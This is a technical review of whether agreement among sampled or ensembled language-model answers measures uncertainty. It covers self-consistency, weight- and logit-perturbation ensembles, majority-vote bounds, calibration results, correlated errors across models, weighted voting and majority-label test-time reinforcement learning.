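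Randomised prior functions, which Osband and others proposed in 2018, are meant to make ensemble members disagree where data are missing. Member $j$ predicts $f_j(x)+\beta\,p_j(x)$, where $p_j$ is a random network that is never trained. Near the training data, $f_j$ learns to cancel the effect of $p_j$, so the members agree. Elsewhere, $f_j$ isn't trained to do this, so the members' predictions can spread out. The size of the spread depends on $\beta$, which, like any prior, has to be chosen in advance. The method is better suited to gaps in the data than to misleading cues within the data. If grass predicts "cow" in every training photograph, relying on the grass still helps every member fit the labels.

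## Do votes measure uncertainty in large language models?

Training even one large language model takes so much computation that few people can train several separately to form an ensemble. Researchers get votes with less computation by asking one model the same question repeatedly, asking copies of a model with slightly altered weights, or asking several existing models.

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Wang and others introduced self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of reasoning for a question and returns the most common final answer.

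### What each vote share estimates

When a language model answers the same prompt repeatedly, an answer's vote share estimates the probability that this model gives that answer with this prompt and these settings. It does not estimate a posterior vote probability, because all the votes come from a single set of weights. The vote share also depends on the sampling temperature, which reshapes the model's probabilities as temperature scaling does. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model assigns A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. As the number of samples grows, A's vote share approaches 0.6 at temperature 1, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.88 at 0.2, although the weights are the same in all three cases.

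*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats the vote share as a measure of how strongly the model favours its answer, not as the probability that the answer is correct. The vote share was still related to that probability in all 36 combinations of model and dataset the paper examined.

When the voters are copies of a model with altered weights, an answer's vote share estimates how often that answer occurs under the random changes the experimenter chose. With different models, the share depends on which models are included, so adding two near-duplicates of one model roughly triples that model's vote.

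### Copies with slightly altered weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, adapt a pretrained model to a task without any gradient descent:

1. Make up to 5,000 copies of the model and add small Gaussian noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on a small set of labelled examples from the task.
3. Keep the best copies, typically 50, and take their majority vote on new questions.

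With the same training computation, this method mostly matched or beat standard ones, including reinforcement learning, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Gan and Isola's explanation is that good solutions to many tasks are densely packed around the weights of a large pretrained model. In models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the fraction of randomly altered copies that improved on the original grew with size, and copies that did well on one task often did badly on others. Some of the improvement was superficial. On school maths problems, a 3-billion-weight model gained 12.3 percentage points from solving problems it had got wrong, and 19.0 points from putting answers it already had into the required format.

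The procedure resembles sampling from a posterior, with the noise as the prior and the scores as the evidence. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a fixed fraction of the copies is kept, such as the top 1%, the distribution of the kept copies approaches the noise distribution restricted to scores above a threshold as the number of copies grows. A version-space posterior has the same form, except that it restricts the prior to models that fit every label. But the experimenter chooses both the size of the noise and the fraction to keep, usually to get good accuracy, so the vote share has no fixed Bayesian meaning.

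Dufour and colleagues also question whether the weights need to change. They freeze the model and give each voter one random number for every token in the vocabulary. The voter adds these same numbers to the model's logits at every step of every question and always writes the highest-scoring token. Selection and voting stay the same. The table gives accuracy for a model with 7 billion weights and 50 voters in each ensemble.

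| Task | One answer, no sampling | Altered weights | Altered logits | Repeated answers, no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| School maths | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| Competition maths | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Short programs | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| Chemical reactions | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

The altered-weight voters were the best of 5,000 candidates, while the altered-logit voters were the best of only 1,000. When both methods had 5,000 candidates, Dufour and colleagues found no significant difference between them on 22 of 28 pairs of model and task, and each method did better on three of the other six. Small changes to the weights seem to act mainly by shifting the logits. A linear approximation of that shift reproduced about 90% of the token choices that the weight noise had changed.

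Selection matters more for weak models. On the arithmetic puzzles, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 34.3% with repeated answers at the best temperature and 37.4% with selected altered copies. On the chemistry task, its selected copies gave the most common reaction type for 76% of questions and scored 24.9%. Always giving that type would have scored 31.9%.

So the thicket explanation isn't needed to account for these gains. It may still be right about larger models, since the reply's language experiments only covered models with up to 7 billion weights.

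### The vote settles on the most frequent answer

Let $q(a)$ be the probability that a random voter gives answer $a$, and let $\gamma$ be the lead of the most frequent answer over the runner-up. With $A$ possible answers and $K$ independent, unselected voters, Dufour and colleagues prove that the vote returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

$$1-(A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

The formula also covers repeated answers from one model. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the lead is 0.2. With 50 votes, the bound guarantees only a 63% chance that the majority picks the more common answer, although the true chance is about 90%. With 500 votes, the bound guarantees more than 99.99%.

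The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. If the correct answer is the one at 40%, a single sample is right 40% of the time, a vote of 50 about 8% of the time, and a vote of 500 almost never. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes that extra samples in self-consistency remove the randomness of sampling, but errors remain on questions where some other answer is more probable than the correct one. Measuring how often this happens requires labelled questions.

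The most frequent answer can even depend on how the votes are generated. In an example from Dufour and colleagues, a model writes two tokens, preferring A to B by 60 to 40 for the first and B to A by 60 to 40 for the second. The correct answer is AB. Ordinary sampling draws the two tokens separately, so AB is the most common answer, at 36%. A voter with a fixed preference for A, however, tends to write A both times. When voters have fixed preferences that keep the same 60 to 40 split for each token, AA and BB get 40% each and AB only 20%. A large vote is then right with ordinary sampling and wrong with fixed preferences, although the model and the question are the same.

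### Does agreement predict correctness?

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The rows for Anthropic's Claude models come from a smaller check with 48 questions and ten answers per question.

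| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on those questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No figure | 20% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 36% | 35% |

In both families, the largest model's votes agreed most and were the worst calibrated. GPT-4.1's majority answers had an average vote share of 0.89 but were right only 48% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4.1 mini's. These error rates do not carry over to newer models, and Ding notes that a few of the questions look ambiguous or mislabelled. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same on only 35% of them.

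A vote share can be badly calibrated and still rank answers well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing). The Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning using the same weights. With eight answers per problem, the AUROC of the 8-billion-weight model was lower with reasoning than without it, at 0.92 versus 0.95 on competition maths and 0.81 versus 0.87 on four other benchmarks.

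Reasoning made wrong answers more alike. On competition maths, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without it, and the rate rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks. This makes voting less effective, because a wrong answer is more likely to win the vote when the mistakes agree. But the models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning, and the fraction of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. On competition maths the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement both with and without reasoning.

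Measures of agreement miss errors that a model repeats in every answer. Althoubi describes a 2025 study by Tan and others that drew fifteen answers per question. Semantic entropy, the entropy of the answers after grouping those with the same meaning, detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when the answers varied. When all the answers made the same mistake, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement among three extra answers was the weakest confidence signal for both a DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet on trivia questions. All three extra answers supported the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

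*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) likewise calls agreement an unreliable confidence signal for agents, which are models that act over several steps. Agreement is more useful for saving computation. In Ding's data, stopping sampling once the answers agreed cut the number of samples by 60% without raising the majority's error.

Labelled questions can be used to correct a vote share, but the correction may not transfer to other models. Althoubi combined agreement with five other signals into one confidence score. A score fitted to Google's Gemma models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34% on the Olmo models, compared with 10% for a score fitted to Olmo itself.

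### Different models and the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether votes from different companies' models are closer to independent evidence. On two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models that were both wrong on a question gave the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
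|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different architectures. Random guessing is a low baseline for this overlap, because models choose some wrong options more often than others, but the overlap itself matters for a vote.

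Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. If instead they were both wrong on 12% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, an answer they agreed on would be right 91% of the time.

Ding found similar overlap between models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%), compared with the 38% expected from each model's answering habits. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of 12, but 12 questions are too few to be conclusive.

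Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, where such overlap can lead every firm to reject the same applicants. Each simulated firm ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so the 20% includes shared correct judgements as well as shared errors.

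### Unequal votes

If some models are more accurate than others, equal votes waste information. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that with $K$ options and models that err independently given the correct answer, the best rule gives a model with accuracy $x$ the weight

$$\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.30 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 1.50. If the stronger model picks A and two of the weaker models pick B, A wins by 3.30 to 3.01, although B has two thirds of the votes. The same assumptions give A a probability of 55% and B 41%. If the two weaker models were each right 70% of the time, B would win.

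Calculating the weights requires the models' accuracies, and measuring those takes labelled questions. Ai and colleagues therefore also use how often the models agree, which can be counted without labels. With two options and independent errors, two equally accurate models that agree on 68% of questions must each be right 80% of the time (if they beat guessing), because $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Shared mistakes make this estimate too high. If they raised the same two models' agreement to 80%, the calculation would put their accuracy at 89%. Ai and colleagues report that their rules beat majority voting on standard benchmarks and on data from a maternal health programme, and they extend the theory to models whose errors are not independent.

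For equally accurate voters, the rule reduces to a plain majority vote, which they apply to repeated answers from one model. These answers share the model's mistakes, so the rule's probabilities would be far too confident even where its choice is sensible. Weighting repeated answers by other signs of confidence doesn't help much either. Althoubi tried seven such methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

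### Training a model on its own majority

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model learns from questions without labels. It answers each question many times, and training uses the majority answer as the label and rewards the answers that match it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the errors in these labels into two kinds. Either the answer the model gives most often is wrong, or the majority answer in the sample is not the one the model gives most often. More samples reduce only the second kind of error, as in the 60-to-40 example.

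The outcome therefore depends on the model's initial accuracy. On the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, the basic method raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights from 72.4% to 76.1%, but lowered that of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 39.5% to 10.9%.

Wang and colleagues followed one collapse with the smaller model on 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Nearly all the majority labels were wrong. During training, the average vote share of the winning answer climbed towards 1 while accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy started at only 0.8% of attempts, so it had little room to fall, but the vote share changed from a weak signal to a completely misleading one.

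The paper's own method takes more cautious training steps on questions where the vote is split. It raised the smaller model's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro questions to 45.3%, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings. It cannot protect against a large majority for a wrong answer, because a high vote share makes the method less cautious. On the competition problems, the smaller model collapsed with this method too.
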